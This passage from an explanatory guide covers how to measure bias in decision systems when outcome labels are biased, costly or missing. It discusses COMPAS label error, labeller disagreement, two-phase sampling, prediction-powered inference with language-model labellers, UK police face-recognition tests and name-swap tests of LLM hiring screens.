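With random under-recording, group B has 56 recorded true positives, 14 false negatives, 114 false positives and 816 true negatives. If 30 positive cases went unrecorded, the actual false positive rate is between 9.3% and 12.7%, and the actual true positive rate is between 56% and 86%. Group B's apparent disadvantage in false positive rate would disappear if 24 positive cases had gone unrecorded and the system had flagged them all.

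Fogliato and colleagues reanalysed COMPAS, whose scores had appeared calibrated by race. For simplicity, they assumed that the records captured every Black defendant who reoffended, so the hidden cases were additional white defendants whose reoffending went undetected. If 4% of white defendants were hidden cases, the scores could fail a regression test of calibration. At 7%, they might fail it whatever scores the hidden cases had. In a test that compared the groups at each score separately, 20 hidden cases were enough to make the scores fail if all 20 had a score of 8 out of 10. When the number of hidden cases that could share a score was limited, it took 30.

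They also tested the argument that the gaps in COMPAS's error rates simply reflect different rates of reoffending. Even if undetected reoffending by white defendants accounted for the whole 12-point difference in recorded reoffending rates in ProPublica's original data, the error-rate gaps would not necessarily disappear. Under most assumptions about which white defendants had avoided arrest, they would be larger than measured.

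In Pennsylvania sentencing data, a tool the researchers built appeared to overestimate white offenders' risk, because police rearrested them less often than Black offenders with the same score. Label error could explain this disparity, since the scores could be calibrated if 6.9% of white reoffenders had avoided detection.

These calculations do not show whether that many people avoided arrest, or whether those people had the scores needed to change the result. Outside evidence can help a tester judge how likely that is. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, although Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal policing affects arrests for violence less, so they are probably a better label than drug arrests. *The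 Fragility of Fairness* (2024) reproduces the bounds on error rates and warns that unrealistic assumptions can make sensitivity analysis dangerously misleading.

### When people produce the labels

Many recorded outcomes are judgements rather than events. Managers rate employees, moderators decide whether posts are offensive, and Amsterdam's staff decided which welfare applications deserved investigation. If they judge one group more harshly, a model can learn to do the same and then appear accurate when a tester compares its outputs with their judgements.

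*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) shows how a model can learn gender bias from recorded scores even when the gender field is left out. The researchers used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. They treated these scores as the truth, then created biased versions by adding points for men and subtracting them for women. They trained models on numerical representations of each application's text, which still revealed gender almost perfectly. By their formula, adding an average of one point for men and subtracting one for women would shift the model's average score by about 1.8 points in favour of the male version of an otherwise similar application.

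Having several people label each case removes some errors but not the ones they share. Suppose five labellers each wrongly call 20% of one group's harmless posts offensive. If they make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will mislabel about 6% of these posts. If they all mislabel the same posts because they misunderstand the same slang, the vote will still mislabel 20%, even though the labellers agree perfectly.

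Recent studies suggest that much of the disagreement between labellers is systematic. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that labels for US election posts varied with the labeller's ideology. The association, measured by Cramér's V (0 for no association, 1 for a perfect one), was 0.27 for labelling a post as speculation, 0.17 for hate speech and 0.06 for conspiracy. Most of the variation therefore had other sources, but the choice of labellers could still affect a test. In a case study on judging how sentences relate, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that labellers had stable individual habits and that certain pairs of labellers consistently agreed or disagreed.

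A tester might ask members of the affected group to supply the labels, which can bring in knowledge that other labellers lack. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on disagreement between labellers, cites work in which community insiders and academics interpreted gang-related language differently. But it also notes that the effects of identity depend on the task and do not reliably predict how an individual will label. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) adds that comparing insiders with outsiders hides disagreement among the insiders. It is therefore better to recruit several people from each group and keep their answers separate than to recruit only one.

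Overall scores can hide disagreement between labellers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports large disagreements between pools of labellers on individual items, which small leaderboards concealed. A bias tester should recalculate the gap using each pool's labels. If only some pools' labels show a disparity, the finding depends on which pool's labels the organisation adopts.

### Why more data can make the result worse

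Collecting more cases reduces chance variation but not label bias. In the example with random under-recording, the false gap of 2.3 points would not be statistically significant with 1,000 people in each group, but would be highly significant with 10,000 in each and the same errors.

More training data can also worsen the disparity. Li and colleagues used US census data that recorded whether people earned more than $50,000. To simulate a fairer label, they changed some women's outcomes to positive until women and men had equal rates of positive outcomes. They then trained a model on the original label, using an algorithm that chose which person to label next, aiming to improve both accuracy and fairness. They started with ten labelled people and had a labelling budget of 200.

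The model was less accurate for men when measured against the original label, and the gap shrank as it received more data. When accuracy was measured against the simulated label, the model was less accurate for women, and the gap grew with more data. A team that relied on the original label would have tried to help the wrong group and taken the shrinking gap as evidence of success.

The same pattern appeared with 1,471 real tweets, each labelled by about ten crowd workers. For each tweet, Li and colleagues deliberately used the label from the worker most biased against African American English. As they trained on more of these labels, the accuracy gap between dialects appeared to shrink while the true gap grew. Both experiments involved strong label bias, so they show that more data can do harm, but not how often it does. In a simulated lending example, *On the Societal Impact of Machine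 Learning* likewise found that fairness constraints failed when they relied on a biased label.

### Checking the labels

The most useful check is a second measure with different sources of error. For health need, a tester might use laboratory results alongside costs. A second caseworker who reads the same incomplete file is less useful, because both caseworkers may miss the same facts. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend obtaining the true label for a small subset of cases when it would cost too much to obtain it for everyone. Even a modest subset can help a tester compare possible labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions by race in 1,024 patients.

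Another check is blind relabelling, in which new reviewers judge a sample without seeing the original label or the system's recommendation. The tester should also hide each person's group where possible, although names or dialect may reveal it. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which audits labels on job adverts, explains that a reviewer who can see the pay may be more inclined to label a highly paid job as remote. This would build the supposed link between pay and remote work into the labels.

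The sample should include flagged and unflagged cases from each group, because their labels may contain different errors. Finding no errors in a small sample is only weak evidence that the labels are correct. If a check of n cases finds none, a rough upper limit on the error rate is 3/n. In the example where half of the missed cases were never discovered, group B has 820 unflagged people recorded as negative, ten of them wrongly. A random check of 100 of these people would find none of the ten errors about 27% of the time. The upper limit would then be 3%, or about 25 hidden cases, so the true positive rate could be as low as 70% instead of the measured 88.9%.

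Software can flag suspicious labels without new review by finding those that do not fit the general pattern. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) used this approach to detect which groups had more label errors in medical and other images. The approach works for moderate bias but can fail when the errors are so consistent that they look like the normal pattern. The results can give a reason to relabel a group's cases, but they do not estimate the group's error rate.

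The tester should also compare how often reviewers agree in each group. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, adjusts for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa depends on base rates. If two reviewers agree on 90% of cases, kappa is 0.80 when each labels 50% of cases positive, but only 0.44 when each labels 10% positive. A lower kappa for one group may therefore reflect fewer positive cases rather than worse labels, so the tester should also report raw agreement.

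The direction of disagreement is often more informative than its amount. If blind reviewers reverse 15% of positive labels in group B but 5% in group A, the original labels probably overstate how many people in group B have the outcome. The tester can use these rates in the sensitivity analysis instead of guessing how many labels are wrong.

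## What labels cost, and how to manage with fewer

Producing and checking a ground-truth label both take skilled people's time. Obtaining one can also mean getting a second opinion, waiting for the outcome, burdening the person checked, and accepting losses from decisions made at random. Together these often determine how large a test an organisation can run.

### What 21,800 labels cost

Expert time is the easiest part to document. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (Gao and Gronsbell, 2025) reports that an annotator needs 2 to 15 minutes to label a medical image, while crowd workers can label everyday photographs at two per second. A hospital discharge summary can take up to 10 minutes and often needs several clinicians. Elzayn and colleagues put the cost of a tax audit at $23 or $370, depending on the claimant's business income. A language model is far cheaper.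 *JudgeLM* (2023) reports spending about $4,000 on 100,000 judgements from GPT-4, or 4 cents each.

The table applies these figures to the earlier test for a 5-point gap in true positive rates, which needed 21,800 labelled cases.

| Label | Cost of one | Cost of 21,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical image, one reader | 2–15 minutes | 730–5,450 hours |
| Discharge summary, one reader | Up to 10 minutes | Up to 3,600 hours |
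| Tax credit audit, ordinary claimant | $23 | $500,000 |
| Tax credit audit, substantial business income | $370 | $8.1 million |
| GPT-4 judgement, 2023 price | $0.04 | $870 |

Having a second clinician read each image quickly raises the cost. If two clinicians spend five minutes each on every image, and a third settles the 10% of cases where they disagree, the test takes about 3,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $150 an hour, that costs $570,000.

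Collecting labels can also cause delays, loan losses and a burden on the people investigated. A three-year loan takes three years to produce its label, and by then the lender may have replaced the model. The lender that approved a random fifth of its rejected applicants made 148 extra loans, of which 68 defaulted. If each default cost $2,000, each outcome cost about $900, before counting interest from the borrowers who repaid. If an agency investigated 21,800 claims and 10% contained overpayments, about 19,600 people would go through an investigation that found nothing.

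Each new hospital that deploys the model must pay for its own labels, because its patients are different. If 50 hospitals each ran the $570,000 test, they would spend about $29 million. A new model version does not always require new labels. Because the labels describe the images, a hospital can test the new version on images it has already labelled, as long as its patients have not changed and the vendor has not used those images to tune the model.

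### Using cheap information to choose cases

Most of those 21,800 labels contribute little, since only about 2,200 of the cases have the outcome. Two-phase sampling is meant to use the budget better. The tester first collects cheap information on everyone, such as the system's score or the result of a quick automated check. The tester then uses that information to set each case's chance of selection, draws a random sample for expert labelling, and weights each sampled case by one divided by its chance of selection.

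The agency in the earlier example flagged 1,000 of a group's 10,000 claims, and checking 500 flagged and 500 unflagged claims left a margin of error of about 10 points. Suppose a comparison with payroll records marks 900 of the unflagged claims as doubtful.

| | Claims | Checked | Overpaid among those checked | Claims each represents | Estimated overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 5 | 600 |
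| Unflagged, doubtful | 900 | 250 | 75 | 3.6 | 270 |
| Unflagged, other | 8,100 | 550 | 6 | 14.7 | 88 |

The estimated true positive rate is 600/958, or 63%, with a margin of error of about 6 points. A simple random sample would need about 2,400 labels, instead of 1,000, to be as precise.

The tester must still check some claims that look clean. Leaving out the last row would raise the estimate to 69%, and extra labels in the other rows would not correct it. If payroll records are less informative for one group, perhaps because its members do more cash work, more of that group's overpayments will be in the last row. That group's estimate will be less precise but not biased.

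Pinterest uses this design every day to estimate what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score, and a small constant gives low-scoring items a chance too. If the risk scores become less accurate, the weighting keeps the estimate sound, but the margin of error grows. Pinterest breaks down the same daily sample in many ways, such as by viewers' country. A bias tester could similarly use one sample to compare sexes, age groups and ethnic groups, if it contains enough people from each.

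A simpler design captures much of the benefit. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of using automatic scores to reduce the number of human labels needed on four datasets of language model answers. It recommends starting by dividing cases into ten bands by score, labeling the same proportion of each band, and averaging the human labels. Unequal proportions sometimes did better, but they did worse when the scores indicated high confidence and the human labels still varied. When the researchers used a pilot sample to set the proportions and reused its labels in the final estimate, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

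### Prediction-powered inference

Cheap labels can also enter the estimate itself. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced a method that gives valid confidence intervals however the cheap labeller works. The tester obtains a cheap label for N cases, and both a cheap and an expert label for a random sample of n others:

estimate = average cheap label over the N cases + average of (expert − cheap) over the n cases

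The second term is the correction. If the cheap labeller marks 54% of claims as overpaid, and the expert labels average 6 points higher than the cheap ones on the same claims, the estimate is 60%. Its variance is

Var(cheap)/N + Var(expert − cheap)/n

When N is very large, the first term is close to zero. Using expert labels alone gives a variance of Var(expert)/n. If the correction has 36% of the outcome's variance, the tester needs only 36% as many expert labels for the same precision.

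A true positive rate is a ratio of two averages, so the tester corrects each one: the share of people who are both flagged and positive, and the share who are positive. If the remaining variance is also 36% for this rate, the number of expert labels needed falls from 21,800 to about 7,850, assuming a practically unlimited supply of cheaply labelled cases. If the cheap labels vary as much as the expert ones, the tester needs about 8,700 expert labels with 218,000 cheap ones, or about 15,700 with 43,600. A small organisation may not have enough cases to save much.

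The saving also depends on how common the outcome is. For yes-or-no labels,

Var(expert − cheap) = share of cases where the two disagree − (average difference)²

When 60% of cases are positive, the outcome's variance is 0.24, and a labeller that disagrees with the expert on about 9% of cases leaves roughly 36% of that variance. When only 10% are positive, a labeller could agree with the expert 90% of the time by calling every case negative. The outcome's variance is then only 0.09, and the same 9% disagreement can leave all of it, in which case the basic method saves no labels.

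*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) improves the method by giving the cheap labels less weight when they are less informative. With large samples, the result is at least as precise as using expert labels alone. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a rule of thumb that this version reduces the number of expert labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between cheap and expert labels, so an R² of 0.5 halves the number.

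Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a labeller is no more accurate than the system under test, no method of correcting the labeller's bias can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half. In their experiments with language models, larger reductions were rare and occurred mainly when a leading model judged a much weaker one. A benefit agency might achieve a larger reduction if its labeller reads the whole case file while the system uses only a few fields.

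The savings from this method also overlap with those from two-phase sampling. Once Liu, Zou and colleagues had sampled within ten score bands, the best fixed correction of this kind reduced the squared error by only a further 1% to 5%, so a tester who has already sampled by score should not expect a second saving of 64%. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines the two methods and finds considerably narrower intervals than the basic correction, particularly where the labeller's accuracy varies between types of case.

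### Why each group needs its own correction

A cheap labeller may be wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group. For example, suppose a system's flags are right 60% of the time in each of two groups of equal size. A language model might label group A's flagged claims accurately but misread the irregular payslips common in group B.

| Share of flags that are right | Group A | Group B | Gap |
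|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 60% | 60% | 0 points |
| Language model's labels | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| After one correction for everyone | 63% | 57% | 6 points |
| After a separate correction for each group | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

A single correction adds the same 3 points to both groups, so it leaves the false gap unchanged. The same fault could hide a real disparity if group B's flags were right more often than group A's.

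Dorner and colleagues show that a labeller that agrees with the truth in a share r of cases can still bias a measured rate by up to 1 − r in either direction. With 95% agreement in each of two groups, the measured gap could be wrong by up to 10 points. Measured rates of rare outcomes are especially sensitive to labelling errors. If 1% of posts from both groups break a rule, and the labeller catches 90% of them but wrongly marks 0.5% of group A's harmless posts and 1.5% of group B's, the measured rates are 1.4% and 2.4%. Dobi and colleagues therefore put more effort into reducing false positives than missed violations.

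Recent experiments give mixed evidence on how often language models err unevenly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible six models' verdicts were to irrelevant cues. Scores ranged from 12.7 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 29.5 (Qwen3-8B) for racial cues, and from 8.9 to 21.7 for gender cues. The model o4-mini was among the less biased overall, at 12.3, but scored 25.5 on race. These models are now old, and susceptibility to a cue does not translate directly into a gap in an audit. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues shifted models' labels by 12 to 13 points. A labeller influenced by a university's name could favour whichever group more often attends prestigious universities.

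*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) found less cause for concern when it compared a model's labels with individual people's judgements on three datasets to check whether the model matched some demographic groups better than others. None of its 21 tests remained significant after correction for multiple testing, although error rates on one dataset ranged from 23% to 39%. On a more clear-cut task, *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 matched a human's labels on 711 of 720 items, and that the nine disagreements were split fairly evenly between directions. But the only human labeller was an author of the study who knew its hypotheses.

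A model's verdicts depend on its instructions as well as on the model itself. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) gave a model sample verdicts to imitate before it judged answers. When a quarter or half of the samples were acceptances, its acceptance rate stayed within 2.5 points of human consensus. When three-quarters were acceptances, the rate rose to 29.5 points above consensus on one dataset and 19.5 on another. A tester who wrote separate prompts for claims in two languages could easily create a disparity between the two language groups. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) adds that different models make different errors, so an uncorrected result also depends on which model the tester chose.

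All of this is a reason to correct language model labels rather than to avoid them. The tester should use the same model and prompt for every case, draw a random expert sample from each group, and calculate the correction separately. Chen, Guo and Li's formula for the gap adds up the remaining variance in each group:

Var(gap) ≈ σ²(A) × (1 − R²(A)) / n(A) + σ²(B) × (1 − R²(B)) / n(B)

where σ² is the outcome's variance and n the number of expert labels. If the outcome varies equally in both groups but R² is 0.67 in group A and 0.30 in group B, the best split gives group B about 59% of the expert labels. A tester who assumed the labeller was equally good for both would divide them evenly.

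Small groups remain a problem, because 40 expert labels give a very uncertain correction. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) adjusts a model's judgements to remove systematic errors in many groups at once, but its guarantees also weaken for rare groups. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a method that replaces expert labels with those of three or more imperfect labellers. It could help where experts are unavailable, but three language models that all misread the same payslips provide little more information than one. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that prediction-powered inference is valid because the expert sample is random, whereas methods that model the labeller's errors can fail when they model those errors incorrectly.

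### Estimating outcomes for unlabelled cases

A tester may not need a separate cheap labeller, because the system's own scores contain information about the missing outcomes. In *Can I Trust My Fairness Metric?*, Ji, Smyth and Steyvers (2020) responded to the cost of labels by developing a Bayesian method that uses these scores. They illustrate the cost with an example in which the smaller group is a fifth of the data, 20% of people in each group have the outcome, and the true positive rates are 95% and 90%. Estimating the gap between those two rates to within one percentage point takes at least 96,000 labels.

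Their method has three steps:

1. Use the labelled cases to learn a curve for each group that converts a score into the probability of the outcome. The groups' curves can differ, but the method assumes that they are related, so a group with few labels borrows information from the others.
2. Apply the curve to every unlabelled case.
3. Calculate the error rates from these probabilities together with the known labels, and repeat with many plausible curves to see how much the gap varies.

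If a group has 200 flagged cases with an average probability of 0.6 and 800 unflagged cases with an average of 0.05, it has an expected 120 true positives and 40 missed cases, so the true positive rate is 75%.

The gains can be large when labels are very scarce. On census data, with ten labelled people, the average error in the estimated accuracy gap between men and women fell from 19.7 points to 5.1 for one type of model. With 200 labels, the error in the gap in true positive rates fell from 16.3 points to 4.3. These figures are averages over repeated samples, and the method did not help on every dataset.

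The method's weakness is that it assumes the shape of the curve. In the example above, raising the unflagged cases' average probability from 0.05 to 0.10 would cut the estimated true positive rate from 75% to 60%. Ji and colleagues noticed that their intervals became overconfident as the number of labels grew. Gao and Gronsbell later simulated a case in which scores worked differently across groups and the assumed curve was wrong, and the method substantially underestimated the gap in true positive rates. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% with 1,000, because the extra labels narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the true gap.

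Gao and Gronsbell's alternative, Infairness, also fills in outcomes for unlabelled cases, but it fits a regression in each group that must include the system's score and its yes-or-no decision. This makes the average filled-in outcome match the average labelled outcome among both flagged and unflagged cases, so the estimated error rates are not systematically wrong even if the regression curve has the wrong shape. They applied it to a model that detects depression from hospital discharge summaries, with 872 labelled patients and 28,766 unlabelled ones. It needed at least 43.5% fewer labels than using the labels alone to measure the two gaps between white and non-white patients with the same precision. Neither gap was statistically significant. A similar reduction would cut the 21,800-label test to about 12,300 labels.

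Infairness still requires the labelled cases to be a random sample, either overall or within each group. The 872 patients would be a poor sample if doctors had chosen them for their unusually clear records. None of these methods can correct wrong expert labels, because they all treat those labels as the truth.

### Choosing each new case from earlier answers

A tester can also use the labels received so far to choose which cases to label next, as the BAFA method does with queries. Machine learning researchers call this active learning, and most of their work on it concerns training models rather than testing them. In *Fair Active Learning in Low-Data Regimes*, Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2023) combine two sampling rules, then weight each case to correct for the uneven sampling. The first rule concentrates on cases where plausible models disagree, which helps improve accuracy. The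 second divides labels equally between the groups, which helps estimate the gap.

An auditor should copy the equal division and the weights but be more careful with the first rule. Cases where models disagree help in deciding where to draw a threshold, but a system's worst errors may be ones that every model makes confidently. If the sampling rule never selects those cases, weighting cannot correct for their absence. Li and colleagues note that such methods also usually assume that every purchased label is correct. An auditor can reserve part of the budget for a simple random sample from each group as a check on the rest.

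### Who pays

A vendor can spread the cost of developing the cheap labeller, the prompt and the software across its customers, but each site needs its own expert labels because the labeller's errors may differ from site to site. If 50 deployments each needed 7,850 expert labels instead of 21,800, they would still need 392,500 in total.

The deployer usually has the case files and the staff who can judge them, so it does much of the labeling. It also benefits from the system, which is a good argument for making it pay for the labels. But a deployer that sets its own budget has a reason to buy too few labels, unless it must show that the gap is within a stated tolerance.

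A regulator can require random checks or pay for them itself. The US tax authority's research audits show that this is possible, and each label is better value for money because the audits support several kinds of analysis. An outside auditor normally cannot open an investigation or demand bank records, so it depends on labels from the organisation under test or on files it can give to its own experts. New York City's mandatory hiring audits avoid this expense because they don't need outcome data, but they don't measure errors.

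Someone with no stake in the result should draw the sample of cases for experts to check, no matter who pays for it, because a vendor or deployer could choose easy cases to make the correction look small. These checks also burden the people whose cases are investigated. Paying each of those people $50 would add $1.09 million to the cost of a test with 21,800 investigations, which would give the agency a stronger reason to use a method that needs fewer.

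## Tests that need no real outcomes

A tester can avoid the cost of labels by building cases whose correct answers are known in advance. For example, a benefit agency could write 500 correct claims and 500 with a deliberate mistake, then count how many of each its system flags. A tester who only wants to know whether a name affects decisions can submit the same file twice under different names and compare the decisions, without knowing whether either is right.

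An organisation can run both tests before launch without affecting any real applicant. But they measure how a system treats cases the tester chose, which may differ from those it will receive.

### Testing police face search with volunteers

UK police use face recognition to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million photographs taken of people when police detained them. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, perhaps from CCTV. The software scores its similarity to the stored photographs and returns the best matches above a threshold. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both check any match and look for other evidence, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Errors in these searches are hard to measure because police would need to know who was in each picture, which is what they are trying to find out.

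The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), published that December, got around this by using 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. The volunteers supplied 3,914 pictures, including custody-style photographs, phone pictures and selfies. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody photographs, with roughly 30,000 from each combination of sex and three ethnic groups. It ran two kinds of search with Cognitec's software, the product police were using:

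- In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photograph of the volunteer. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned it.
- In 3,914 searches, it did not, so anyone the software returned was the wrong person. The false positive identification rate is the share of these searches that returned at least one person above the threshold.

With no threshold, the software ranked the correct person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. The table shows the results at different thresholds.

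| Threshold | Correct person returned | False positives: white | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

A report could show no disparity in false positives or a severe one, depending on whether it gave only the first row or only the third. Going from 0.80 to 0.70 widens the gap between Black and white volunteers' false positive rates from about 5 points to 39, but reduces the ratio between those rates from about 140 to 4.4.

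The ratio at 0.80 is unreliable because the white rate of 0.04% has a standard error of the same size, as it would if a single white volunteer had caused all the false positives behind it. One more such volunteer would have roughly halved the ratio. The gap is much better established, with less than a 0.1% probability of arising by chance. It is still imprecise, because pictures of the same face tend to cause the same mistakes. The 111 Black volunteers supplied roughly 1,080 searches, but the standard error implies that these gave only as much information as about 230 independent searches. For Black women, the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 15%.

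Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives in the test but created a different disparity. The software returned the correct person in 97.9% of searches for Asian volunteers, 91.3% for white volunteers and 86.9% for Black volunteers. The laboratory was mainly concerned with false positives, because they can make someone in the database a suspect. A missed match can leave a crime unsolved.

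### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, over a year before the Home Office published the report. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

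The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But according to the Home Office's summary, the software returned the correct person in over 99% of test searches at the operational setting. At a threshold of 0.85, it did so in only 97.4%, so the operational setting was probably about 0.80 or lower, where the disparities in false positives are large.

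In the test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. In practice, three-quarters of the police searches that had returned possible matches no longer did. Perhaps most of those matches were wrong, or perhaps real pictures are so much worse than the volunteers' that correct matches also scored below the new threshold. The council may also have chosen a threshold above 0.90. The higher threshold would look like a clear improvement if the first explanation is right, but it would have a serious drawback if the second is. To tell which is right, police would have to establish who was in a sample of the pictures, including those that no longer produced a match.

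### How the test differs from real searches

The volunteers' pictures were generally sharp and well posed. Pictures in real use are often blurry or badly posed, and so are some of the photographs they are compared with. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that a "sizeable portion" of the images collected between 2019 and 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition. If poor lighting or old photographs affect one group more than another, the disparity in real use could be larger or smaller than in the test.

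The real database is also about 100 times as large, which gives the software more chances to find a false match. Its mix of people matters too, because most false matches are of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the picture. In the arrest figures that the laboratory cites, white men make up 69% of the six groups and Black women 1%. If the database has the same mix, the software compares a picture of a white man with over 400 times as many white men as in the test, but a picture of a Black woman with only about six times as many Black women. The gap in false matches between the two groups could therefore shrink or even reverse. The laboratory's balanced database is good for isolating the software's own tendencies, but it does not reproduce a police search.

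Who is falsely matched also depends on whom police search for. At a threshold of 0.70, with equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of the top-ranked false matches and white men 4%. When the laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrests, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the mix of people in the searches can matter more than the software's bias. Even so, Black women's share of false matches was about nine times their share of arrests.

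The result applies only to the version tested. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec had already released newer ones. When MPs discussed an earlier laboratory test of another company's system, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, called the test "a snapshot of a single version of a single system", according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

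### A replacement with no errors in the test

The Home Office has chosen software from Idemia to replace Cognitec's. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same volunteers. The lowest score for a correct match was 3,981 and the highest for a false one was 3,051, so any threshold between them gave no errors for any group. (The two companies use different scales.)

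This is clearly better than Cognitec's result, and using the same pictures makes the comparison fair. But the laboratory found the ideal range using the same searches it used to measure errors, and blurred pictures could lower the scores of correct matches. None of the 60 Black women caused a false match in that range, but the sample is so small that, by the 3/n rule, up to about 5% of Black women might cause one, even with a database of this size.

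Disparities reappeared outside the range. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women. Differences between the six groups were not statistically significant overall, which is the laboratory's criterion for counting a system as equitable. A smaller test is easier to pass under that criterion. The laboratory has used the same set of pictures for at least four products, including one from Corsight in the National Physical Laboratory (2026) evaluation, so any peculiarity of these 401 people affects all the results.

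In its *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test, the Home Office promises to base the settings partly on this evidence and to monitor the service in use. An operational test was due in early 2026. In March 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights wrote to the Home Secretary (*Facial Recognition Technology*, 2026) to ask whether police would have to stay within the settings that showed no significant bias, and how the Home Office keeps track of arrests based on mistaken matches.

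The government had asked the police inspectorate to review how forces use these searches. Its November 2026 report found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some users submitted blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, and some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. Neither figure measures how many matches were correct. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey, but this is weak evidence that none occurred because police do not always record when they use the software.

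### Changing only the name

Nobody can change a volunteer's ethnicity and leave the face otherwise the same. With a written application, a tester can come closer by keeping the text and changing the name. The average effect of the name is

effect = (1/n) × Σᵢ [D(xᵢ, a) − D(xᵢ, b)]

where xᵢ is the rest of application i, a and b are names associated with two groups, and D is 1 if the system recommends the applicant and 0 otherwise.

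Suppose a tester submits 1,000 CVs, each with a typically white name and then with a typically Black one. The system recommends 450 of them under both names, 50 only under the white name, 20 only under the Black name, and 480 under neither. The selection rates are 50% and 47%. Only the 70 CVs with different results contribute to the test:

z = (50 − 20) / √(50 + 20) = 3.6

The difference is clearly significant. If the same rates had come from two separate groups of 1,000 applicants, z would have been only 1.3. Detecting a 3-point gap with 80% power takes about 8,700 separate applicants but only about 600 CVs submitted twice, because each CV is compared with itself.

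Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester should also submit some CVs twice under the same name. If 7% of decisions change between these identical submissions, the tester cannot tell from the 70 changed decisions how many applicants lost out because of their names. The net difference of 30 is still evidence of an average effect.

A name can also suggest age, social class or religion. If the tester uses one name per group, any difference between groups might come from something else about those names. Using many names for each group reduces the problem. The tester should calculate the uncertainty across names as well as CVs, because testing more CVs with the same few names doesn't show whether the result holds for other names.

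### Language models that screen applicants

Paired tests of language models have found effects in different directions. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. They assigned the applicants' identities at random, which estimates the same average effect as submitting each CV under two identities. The models gave higher scores to women and lower scores to Black men than to otherwise similar applicants. At a certain cut-off, these differences would change the probability of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

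The size of the measured bias depends partly on the task the model is given. In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025), Rozado gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. Across 70 professions, the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time. When they rated each CV separately, women's scores were negligibly higher. A small preference can decide a choice between two similar CVs while barely affecting a score. Most models also tended to favour the candidate listed first, so a tester who always listed women first would have mistaken this order effect for gender bias.

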